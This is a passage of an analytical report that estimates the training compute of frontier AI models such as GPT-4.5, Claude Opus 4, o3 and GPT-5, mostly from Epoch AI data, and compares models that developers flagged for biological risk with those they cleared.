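Epoch AI estimates 3.4e25 FLOP from the same remark, with a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26. Much of that range comes from the vagueness of "a few tens". With the other inputs unchanged, $20 million would give 1.4e25 and $90 million would give 6.5e25. The hourly GPU price and the utilisation matter about as much. At a fixed $40 million, the estimate is 1.4e25 with GPUs at $3 an hour and 30% utilisation, and 4.8e25 at $1.50 and 50%.

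Anthropic's denial limits the total to less than 1e26, whatever the run cost. The cost is harder to interpret because Anthropic did not say whether the figure included failed attempts or later stages of training. Anthropic may also have used other chips, which deliver a different amount of compute per dollar.

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, as a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's to train". The description of 3.7 Sonnet is practically the same, so the cost method can't show whether 3.7 Sonnet took more compute than 3.5 Sonnet.

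Amodei adds that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. This matters because a developer can train a model on text written by a larger one, and the compute of the smaller model's own run then leaves out much of the computation behind its abilities. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises but does not settle the question of whether to count the larger model's compute in such cases. Training compute as defined here does not include it.

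### Counting chips and days

An analyst who knows how many chips took part and for how long can do without the cost:

compute ≈ chips × days × 86,400 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, this method gives a result close to Epoch AI's estimate. Leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the A100's peak speed as about 0.3e15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation for 95 days, the chips would perform about 2.5e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1e25 FLOP, which would correspond to a utilisation of about 34%.

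If training took 90 to 100 days at 30 to 50% utilisation, the estimate is between 1.7e25 and 3.2e25 FLOP. That range is narrow for this field, but it holds only if the leak is accurate. For this reason, Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, although Epoch's list of large models puts it in the better "low-precision" category.

For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, the inputs are less certain. Epoch AI's spending study set out to estimate what the training run cost, and started from the chips because it had better evidence about them than about the FLOP. It inferred their number partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and thought that the run probably lasted from May to September. The study gives a low and a high value for each input, meant as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Epoch AI does not convert these into FLOP,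 but at 40% utilisation the arithmetic is simple:

| | H100s | Days | Compute at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs low | 40,000 | 90 | 1.2e26 |
| Both inputs high | 100,000 | 165 | 5.7e26 |

The two inputs are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. Assuming they are independent, and using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, the central estimate is about 2.7e26 and the 80% range is about 1.5e26 to 4.6e26. This range does not include uncertainty about utilisation.

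Utilisation may well have been lower than usual. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, which quotes a talk by OpenAI staff about the run, notes that training went much more slowly than predicted until they fixed several problems. At 30% utilisation, the central estimate would be 2.0e26. On the other hand, the staff said that no single cluster had enough chips, so they trained the model across several. A count based mainly on one site could therefore miss some of the hardware.

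Epoch AI's later remarks on the cost of GPT-4.5 provide a rough check on the hardware estimate. Its September 2025 article on GPT-5 uses $200 million as an illustrative pre-training cost for GPT-4.5, while a footnote puts the cost slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, $200 million buys 1.4e26 FLOP and $500 million buys 3.6e26. Both figures are compatible with the hardware estimate but not fully independent of it, since Epoch AI also produced that estimate.

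Analysts can overestimate a model's training compute by counting every chip a company has. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) compares data centres by how many such runs they could complete in a month. But the owner might also use the chips for experiments or to answer customers' questions. Transformer cites one estimate that OpenAI uses 44% of its computing power to answer users. The size of a data centre therefore puts an upper limit on a training run but doesn't show how large the run was.

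xAI disclosed more about Grok 3 than most companies do about their models. Epoch AI estimates 4.6e26 from the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. This is about 22 times its figure for GPT-4. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 133 days to do that much work, which is plausible. Epoch AI gives the estimate its "high-precision" label, although xAI was competing on the size of its computers and had a reason to emphasise the scale of the run. Grok 3 has no published biological determination, so even a precise figure for it says nothing about where the thresholds lie.

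### Using the chip-hours of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI came closest to publishing a compute figure with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it cleared in August 2025. In the model card, OpenAI writes that the training run took 2.1 million H100-hours. That removes the need to guess the price, the number of chips or the length of the run:

2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Utilisation of 30 to 50% gives 2.3e24 to 3.8e24 FLOP. OpenAI does not state which number format it used for pre-training. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an 8-bit run at 40% utilisation would come to about 6.0e24 FLOP.

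The formula based on parameters and tokens offers a check, and the result is surprising. Of the model's 116.8 billion parameters, 5.13 billion are active for each token:

3.0 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 5.13 × 10⁹) ≈ 98 trillion tokens

That is more than six times the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI says only that its dataset had "trillions of tokens", and it may have trained the model on the same text several times. The chips may also have run well below 40% of their peak, a known difficulty with mixture-of-experts models. Some of the hours may have been spent on reinforcement learning, although OpenAI gives the number of hours in its description of pre-training. If gpt-oss-120b had been trained on only as many tokens as Llama, its pre-training would have taken about 4.8e23 FLOP and the chips would have averaged 6% utilisation.

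A reasonable central estimate is 3e24, though it is less certain than the exact number of chip-hours suggests. Even the 8-bit figure is below 1e25. By this estimate, gpt-oss-120b took roughly a tenth of the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet after OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning it did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's biology questions. Evidently, a developer with newer methods can reach high biology scores with far less training compute than the largest models used.

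### Inferring compute from test scores

When a company reveals neither its costs nor its hardware, Epoch AI may estimate a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. This method, called benchmark imputation, relies on the tendency of models with more training compute to score higher.

Epoch AI first collects scores on many benchmarks for models whose compute is known. For each benchmark it then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that relates the score to the compute. A typical curve of this kind has the form:

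score = floor + (ceiling − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

Here C is the training compute, the floor is the score from guessing, and the ceiling is the highest score the curve allows. The constant m sets the compute at which the score is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Epoch AI then uses the curve to find the C that would produce the score of a model whose compute is unknown. It does this separately for each benchmark and takes the median result as its estimate.

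Estimating compute from benchmark scores is unreliable for strong models because the curve flattens near the top. On a hypothetical benchmark with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, where the odds of a correct answer rise in proportion to compute, an increase from 50% to 55% implies about 1.2 times as much compute, while an increase from 90% to 95% implies about 2.1 times as much. A few faulty questions or a different prompt could move a score by five points, which can double the estimate when the score is near the ceiling.

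Better training methods cause a further error, because a newer model can get the same score with less compute. Amodei guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, including gains from better hardware. Comparing a new model with old ones therefore overestimates the new model's compute. Epoch AI limits this error by comparing only with models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not use benchmark scores to estimate compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out too late for a fair comparison. It also avoids the method for reasoning models, whose scores benefit from extra computation while they answer.

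Epoch AI tested the method's accuracy by refitting the curves without certain models of known compute, then comparing its estimates for those models with the true values. It did this for individual models and for the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Left out | True compute | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6× too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1× too high |
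| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9× too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5× too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest model | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1× too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle model | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2× too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest model | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2× too high |

Epoch AI reports an average error of 2.2×, with a 90% range of 1.1× to 5.0×. The errors in the last column, calculated from its published values, also average 2.2×. But there are only seven comparisons, and none are above 3.8e25 FLOP, where accuracy matters most for judging the flagged models.

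Epoch AI imputed training compute for several models that their developers cleared or released before the 2025 decisions. It puts Claude 3 Opus at 1.6e25 FLOP, which it describes as similar to GPT-4. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6e25, close to the 2.9e25 that a cost of $40 million would imply. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods use different evidence. Its figure for GPT-4o is 3.8e25, near the upper end of the 1e25 to 5e25 range it assumed in its spending study. These estimates are too uncertain to rank GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by compute.

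A more basic problem for any study of biological thresholds is that imputed compute is derived from a model's capabilities, which are also the reason developers flag it. A chart of flagged status against imputed compute would therefore show a relationship even if compute had no effect on biological ability. Epoch AI itself advises leaving imputed figures out of any analysis of how benchmark scores depend on compute. The same advice applies to biology, because models that do well on general science questions tend to do well on biology questions too.

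### The two figures for GPT-4.5

Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5's training compute as 6.4e25 FLOP, which it imputed from benchmark scores. The central estimate from the hardware is about four times as large, at 2.7e26 FLOP. The two estimates are only just compatible, even if the imputation has one of its larger errors. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4, which was flagged, is 1.5e26 FLOP. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI cleared, therefore took less than half as much compute as Opus 4 by the benchmark estimate, but nearly twice as much by the hardware estimate.

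The hardware figure is more credible. A total of 6.4e25 FLOP would mean that the chips averaged less than 10% of their peak speed if OpenAI used the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and days, and only 21% even with the smallest cluster and shortest run. OpenAI had trouble with the run, but utilisation that low over several months is hard to believe.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-4.5 also suggest a larger number. In the talk that Lockwood quotes, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, described "aiming for another 10x jump", and staff said that each whole GPT number meant a hundredfold increase. A half step would then be tenfold. Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1e26 FLOP. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow starts from GPT-3, which took 3e23 FLOP, and assumes a hundredfold increase with each whole number. That puts GPT-4 at 3e25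 and, with another tenfold step, GPT-4.5 at 3e26.

Other writers repeat the tenfold figure. Willison, in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, cites notes by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who found the improvements limited for a tenfold increase in training. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives "possibly 10x more", based on a general remark by OpenAI about orders of magnitude. Karpathy, tmychow and the OpenAI staff may all be relying on the same company convention, so their agreement adds little support for the figure. The figure was also a target rather than a measured total, and it could have included gains from better algorithms. But Tootoonchian was explaining why OpenAI needed more machines than one cluster could hold, which suggests that much of the increase was in raw compute.

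OpenAI's prices also suggest that GPT-4.5 is very large. The company charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for output tokens. Prices include a profit margin and depend on demand, however, and training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. Still, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) calls it the company's largest model so far and a step forward in scaling pre-training.

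The low benchmark figure has several possible explanations. GPT-4.5 probably used far more compute than the largest comparison models, and the fitted curves are flattest in that range. OpenAI's staff also said that the supply of some kinds of data had come to limit them more than compute did. If so, additional compute would have raised the scores less than before. Progress in algorithms can't explain the gap, because it makes newer models look larger than they are.

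For the comparison between flagged and cleared models, the best estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is therefore about 2.7e26, with a range of 1.5e26 to 4.6e26. The figure of 6.4e25 is better understood as a measure of performance, since GPT-4.5 did about as well on ordinary benchmarks as one would expect from an efficient model with that much training compute.

### How little supports the figure for Claude Opus 4

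Claude Opus 4 has the best biological evidence of the flagged models but one of the weakest compute estimates. Epoch AI estimates 1.5e26 FLOP and labels the figure "speculative". Anthropic has not published the model's training cost, and Epoch AI doesn't cite a chip count or an estimate imputed from benchmark scores.

Epoch AI bases its estimate for Claude Opus 4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thinks took 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP to train, about as much as GPT-4. Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4 is larger than the Sonnet models, so Epoch AI is almost certain that its training took more compute than 3.5 Sonnet's. It concludes that Opus 4 probably took 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP, which could be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

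Each step is plausible, but only the starting point is supported by numerical evidence (benchmark scores and a remark about cost). The comparison with other companies' models doesn't help much, because GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 differ by a factor of seven in Epoch AI's own list, and Grok 3's 4.6e26 is more than twice the top of the range for Opus 4. The chosen figure of 1.5e26 is also in the upper part of the Opus 4 range, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1e26.

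Epoch AI estimates that Sonnet 4 used 5.0e25 FLOP, a figure it also labels speculative. This is about 1.5 times its estimate for 3.7 Sonnet and equal to the bottom of its range for Opus 4.

Epoch AI's documentation gives speculative estimates a 90% interval of a factor of 31 in either direction, which for Opus 4 would run from about 5e24 to 5e27. The top of that interval is not credible, because Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its data still lists Grok 4, at about 5e26, as the largest known training run. The narrower range of 5e25 to 2e26 is more useful, but it rests on an informed guess about how Anthropic scales its models.

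A little outside evidence supports the direction of the guess. Anthropic told Mollick that 3.7 Sonnet was below 1e26 FLOP and that future models would be much bigger. Opus 4 came out three months later. By the same conversion as before, 1.5e26 FLOP would cost about $210 million, roughly five times the $40 million assumed for 3.7 Sonnet. Even a rough statement from Anthropic about what Opus 4 cost, such as "a few hundred million dollars", would be better evidence than anything now available.

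Epoch AI's compute figures for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the model Anthropic cleared on the same day, are both guesses, and dividing one by the other gives Opus 4 three times the compute of Sonnet 4. If Sonnet 4's figure is right, the range for Opus 4 allows any ratio from one to four, and the uncertainty about Sonnet 4 widens that range. It is reasonable to believe that Opus 4 took more compute, because it is the larger model and Anthropic released the two together.

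## Adding reinforcement learning to the estimate for reasoning models

The training compute of OpenAI's and Google's flagged models is even harder to estimate than that of Claude Opus 4. Benchmark scores are a poor guide because these are reasoning models, and neither company has published how much reinforcement learning it used. An estimate has to start with the compute for the pre-training run and add a plausible range for reinforcement learning.

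### Why benchmark scores overstate the compute

Benchmark imputation fails for reasoning models because a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning can greatly raise their scores, and they then use far more computation on each answer.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* shows roughly how large the error can be. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times what GPT-4o actually had. But o1 most likely took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, its probable predecessor. If GPT-4o took 3.8e25 FLOP, imputation would put o1 at about 3.4e26, when the true total was probably below 4.6e25.

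Dividing every imputed figure by nine or ten would not fix the method, because the gain from reasoning varies with the test. Epoch AI's estimates range from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. With its longest thinking time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. The estimates come from mathematics and general science, so the gain in laboratory biology could be quite different.

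### The formula

A simple formula separates the two stages of training:

total = pre-training × (1 + r)

Here r is the compute for reinforcement learning divided by the compute for pre-training. For a model with 3e25 FLOP of pre-training, a small and a large value of r give:

r = 0.1: 3e25 × 1.1 = 3.3e25 FLOP

r = 2: 3e25 × 3 = 9e25 FLOP

The second r is 20 times the first, but the total is less than three times as large. When r is well below 1, an error in the pre-training figure affects the total more than an error in r.

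*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning among generating attempts, grading them and updating the parameters. Grading takes very little compute if a program can check the answer, but it can take a good deal if another large model does the checking.

Chip-hours are a misleading way to estimate r because chips work less efficiently while a model is generating text. In an Epoch AI article, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10%. If a company spent equal chip time on both stages, at 25% of peak speed in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning, r would be 0.4 rather than the 1 implied by chip-hours.

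A few developers have published enough for outsiders to estimate r. The figures here come from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*

| Model | Reinforcement learning | r |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6e23 FLOP | about 0.2 |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 1.5e23 FLOP | about 0.004 |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | about 4e19 FLOP | below 0.0001 |

The low values for the Nvidia and Microsoft models are a poor basis for estimating r for OpenAI's models. Both had trained on worked solutions written by other reasoning models before reinforcement learning, so they probably had less left to learn during it. DeepSeek-R1 is a better comparison because its benchmark scores were close to o1's. In its spending study, Epoch AI assumed an r between 0.01 and 0.3 for OpenAI's reasoning models up to the December 2024 preview of o3.

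Developers have since been increasing r. In a January newsletter article, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe AI companies as focusing on increasing compute for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) provides some experimental support for doing so. The best share of the compute budget to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, which corresponds to r rising from about 0.05 to 0.47. That result is for a model with only 20 million parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to large models.

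### o1, o3 and ChatGPT agent

Epoch AI lists o1 and o3 as probably above 1e25 FLOP but gives no figure for either. If o1 started from GPT-4o, and OpenAI used about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek did for R1, then r was about 0.016 and total training compute was 3.9e25 FLOP. The true r may have been higher, because o1 costs more to run than R1 and is probably a larger model, so each attempt at a problem during training would have taken more compute.

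A graph in OpenAI's launch presentation for o3 shows the final version of the model with ten times the training compute of o1. Epoch AI thinks the graph almost certainly shows only reinforcement learning compute, because the earliest version of o1 on it scores around 25% on a difficult mathematics competition with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. That score would be very unlikely if the model had received no other training.

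Ten times R1's reinforcement learning compute is 6e24 FLOP. Adding that to GPT-4o's 3.8e25 gives o3 an r of about 0.16 and a total of 4.4e25 FLOP. This total is consistent with a footnote in which Epoch AI lists o3 among the leading models trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP, so the limit is about 6.3e25, and with GPT-4o as the base, o3's r could be no higher than about 0.66.

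The base model's training compute is the least certain part of this estimate. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, which would put o3 between 1.6e25 and 5.6e25 FLOP with the same amount of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also thinks o3 may have been built on GPT-4.1, a later model for which it has no compute figure.

For ChatGPT agent, the only clue is OpenAI's description of it as "in the same family as OpenAI o3". The likeliest meaning is that the two models share a pre-training run. If so, the size of that run cancels out when one total is divided by the other:

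agent ÷ o3 = (1 + r of the agent) ÷ (1 + r of o3)

Suppose o3's r was 0.16. If the agent had twice as much reinforcement learning as o3, it would have taken 14% more training compute, or about 5.0e25 FLOP. With ten times as much, it would have taken 2.2 times o3's total, or about 9.9e25 FLOP. OpenAI flagged the agent three months after releasing o3 and has not disclosed how much training it added in between.

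"Family" has no fixed technical meaning, however, so the phrase does not establish that the agent used the same pre-training run as o3, or whether OpenAI started from the finished o3 or an earlier version. It also sets no lower or upper limit on the agent's compute. A figure close to o3's is a reasonable guess, but it is not a separate estimate, because that phrase is its only evidence about the agent.

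### GPT-5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. This estimate covers the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI flagged for biological risk. OpenAI confirms in the system card that it used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason, but doesn't disclose how much.

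Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the first time a GPT model had used less than its predecessor. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. New reinforcement learning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training.

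OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to a shortage of time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and a large supply of suitable problems, and each experiment takes longer with a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI applied as much reinforcement learning as it could to a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, although Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

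GPT-5's pre-training plausibly used about 3e25 FLOP. A tenth of the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 (2.7e26) is 2.7e25, which is between Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an analysis on LessWrong, also suggests that OpenAI probably reused the pre-trained model behind GPT-4o for o3 and later for GPT-5.1.

A range of 0.1 to 2 for r covers most of the reasonable possibilities. The lower end assumes that OpenAI had hardly increased reinforcement learning since o3. If growth had continued at the pace between o1 and o3, tenfold in about four months, r would have risen from 0.16 to 1.6 by GPT-5's release in August. With a 3e25 base, the total is between 3.3e25 and 9e25 FLOP, with a logarithmic midpoint of about 5e25. For the total to equal the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, r would have to be 8.

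A weakness of Epoch AI's conclusion is that it depends on GPT-4.5 having been as large as the hardware suggests. If GPT-4.5 took the 6.4e25 FLOP that Epoch AI lists for it, GPT-5 would have taken more compute at any r above about 1.1.

The other weak point is that a small model can still have a large training run. Judging by its chip-hours, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b may have processed around 98 trillion tokens. Pre-training a model with 250 billion active parameters on that many tokens would take about 1.5e26 FLOP, and an r of about 0.8 would bring its total training compute level with GPT-4.5's. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the size of gpt-5-thinking, so this is only a possibility, but a model's low price and fast responses don't rule it out.

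A shortage of chips would not have prevented another run of 2.7e26 FLOP, which would have needed only about 87,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. According to Transformer, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He thinks a run of 1e27 FLOP, the next full step after GPT-4, would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months, which makes it unlikely that GPT-5 was that large. Transformer also reports that GPT-5 used less pre-training than its predecessor, but its source is Epoch AI, so the article does not independently support the claim.

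GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and about 5e25 FLOP is a reasonable central estimate. That is close to the estimate for o3, and the uncertainty in both is far larger than the difference between them.

### Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4

Google has not published the training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Deep Think. Epoch AI thinks Pro probably took more than 1e25 FLOP, because Google had the hardware and probably built Pro on a model at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro, for which Epoch AI imputes 1.6e25 FLOP. This likely minimum doesn't indicate how much higher the true figure is.

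The ratio of Deep Think's training compute to Pro's may be easier to guess than either total. If the two models share a pre-training run, as their common family name suggests, its compute cancels out of the ratio, as it does for o3 and ChatGPT agent, and any difference in training compute comes from r. The two could therefore have almost the same training compute, even though Google flagged one and cleared the other.

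xAI has said more about Grok 4, though not enough to settle its size. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company said it spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Without a figure for Grok 3, this gives only a ratio. Grok 4's r would be 0.1 if Grok 3's was 0.01 and the two had equal pre-training, but it would be 1 if Grok 3's was 0.1.

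Epoch AI's summary of its data gives Grok 4 about 5e26 FLOP, but its own estimate of the chip time suggests a lower number. Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours, based on what xAI disclosed about Grok 3 and a guess at how much larger the new run was:

246 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Reaching 5e26 would have required the chips to average about 56% of their 16-bit peak. That is above the usual range even for pre-training and far above what reinforcement learning normally achieves, though some use of faster 8-bit arithmetic could explain it. Transformer mentions other estimates closer to 1e26 and a claim of 1e27, which it describes as dubious. A range of about 2.7e26 to 5e26 covers both the chip-hour calculation at 30 to 50% utilisation and Epoch AI's published total. Even the low end is three times the top of the range for GPT-5.

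### Work that the totals leave out

Counting only the final training run keeps the models comparable, but it excludes work that may have contributed greatly to their capabilities.

Experiments are the largest omission. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. Including everything else would raise OpenAI's costs about tenfold. The FLOP would rise by less, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

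Counting the compute used for experiments could also reverse the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, despite its smaller final training run. However, this spending is hard to assign to one model because the same experiment may improve several.

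The totals also leave out the compute behind any training text that a larger model wrote, as in distillation, where a model learns from a stronger one's answers. Suppose a model with a 5e25 training run had learned partly from text written by a model the size of GPT-4.5. There are at least three ways to count it:

- Leaving the teacher out gives 5e25.
- Counting only the writing adds little. If the teacher had 500 billion active parameters and wrote a trillion tokens, at 2 FLOP per parameter and token, that would add 1e24 and bring the total to 5.1e25.
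- Counting the teacher's whole training run gives 3.2e26, more than six times the original figure.

The second method seems fairest if the teacher also had other uses, but it doesn't reflect that the smaller model could not have learned the same things without the larger run. No public information shows how much of this kind of training OpenAI did for gpt-5-thinking. Companies can also train their models on the outputs of another company's model. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

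### Compute spent at the time of use

A model also uses compute each time it answers a question, and using more at this stage can make it more capable without changing its training compute. In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Brown (2026) presents this as the main novelty of reasoning models.

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion active parameters would therefore need about 1e14 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first reasoned for 50,000 tokens, it would need about 1e16 FLOP, and eight such attempts in parallel would take 8e16 FLOP, or 800 times as much as the short answer. The model would have to answer about 600 million questions this way to use as much compute as a 5e25 FLOP training run.

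These methods help a model without changing its parameters. With long reasoning, the model can break a problem into steps and correct its mistakes. With parallel attempts, the system can explore several approaches and choose or combine the best, as Deep Think does. A browser supplies facts the model never learned or can't recall reliably, and a terminal lets it run exact calculations or specialised software.

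Longer thinking can have a large effect on performance. To separate this effect from that of reasoning training, Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, which made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if the total gain were 10×, each would account for a factor of about three. This assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is essentially 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Epoch AI considers plausible but can't confirm.

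Using OpenAI's published benchmark results, Ord finds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that a hundredfold increase in compute at the time of use improves performance about as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Starting from the 6e23 FLOP estimated for DeepSeek-R1, a 10,000-fold increase would take 6e27 FLOP, more than ten times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Changing a model's settings so that it uses more compute when answering can therefore improve performance by an amount that would be impractical to reach through reinforcement learning alone.

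More compute does not always help, as Wallace and colleagues found when they let copies of gpt-oss-120b vote on answers. Some of the benefit also depends on earlier training, since a model has to learn to reason at length or use a browser well. If ChatGPT agent had extra reinforcement learning for its tools, r should include that compute but not the compute used for searches it runs for a user.

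## Comparing the models above and below the thresholds

Developers flagged four models between May and August 2025: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5. Only Opus 4 and GPT-5 have their own compute estimates, and both are speculative. ChatGPT agent's estimate is adjusted from o3's, and Deep Think has none. The comparison therefore depends mainly on the Opus 4 and GPT-5 estimates, however many cleared models it includes.

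### The combined table

| Model | Release | Determination | Estimate (FLOP) | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | cleared | 1.6e25 | 7e24 to 3.5e25 | low-precision |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | cleared | 3.8e25 | 1e25 to 5e25 | low-precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | cleared | 3.6e25 | 1e25 to 4e25 | low-precision |
| o1 | December 2024 | cleared | 3.9e25 | 1.1e25 to 5.1e25 | speculative |
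| Grok 3 | February 2025 | unassessed | 4.6e26 | none published | high-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | cleared | 3.4e25 | 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 | low-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | cleared | 2.7e26 | 1.5e26 to 4.6e26 | low-precision |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | cleared | none | probably above 1e25 | speculative |
| o3 | April 2025 | cleared | 4.4e25 | 1.6e25 to 5.6e25 | speculative |
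| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | cleared | 5.0e25 | 2.5e25 to 1.0e26 | speculative |
| **Claude Opus 4** | May 2025 | **flagged** | 1.5e26 | 5e25 to 2e26 | speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | unassessed | 5e26 | 2.7e26 to 5e26 | speculative |
| **ChatGPT agent** | July 2025 | **flagged** | about 5e25 | 1 to 2.2 times o3 | speculative |
| **Gemini 2.5 Deep Think** | August 2025 | **flagged** | none | probably close to 2.5 Pro | speculative |
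| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | cleared | 3e24 | 2.3e24 to 6.0e24 | low-precision |
| **GPT-5** | August 2025 | **flagged** | 5e25 | 3.3e25 to 9e25 | speculative |

The table uses the confidence labels from Epoch AI's list of large models and applies the same labels to models without a figure in the list. For GPT-4.5, it gives the hardware estimate instead of the 6.4e25 that Epoch AI imputed from benchmark scores.

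The ranges have different meanings. Those for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The range for Claude 3 Opus extends by a factor of 2.2 in both directions, which is the average error of benchmark imputation. Epoch AI gives no range for Sonnet 4, so the one in the table is an assumed factor of two in either direction, as wide as the range for Opus 4.

### Comparisons within each company

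Of the three Anthropic models, the company flagged only Opus 4, which by the central estimates took 3 times as much training compute as Sonnet 4 and 4.4 times as much as 3.7 Sonnet.

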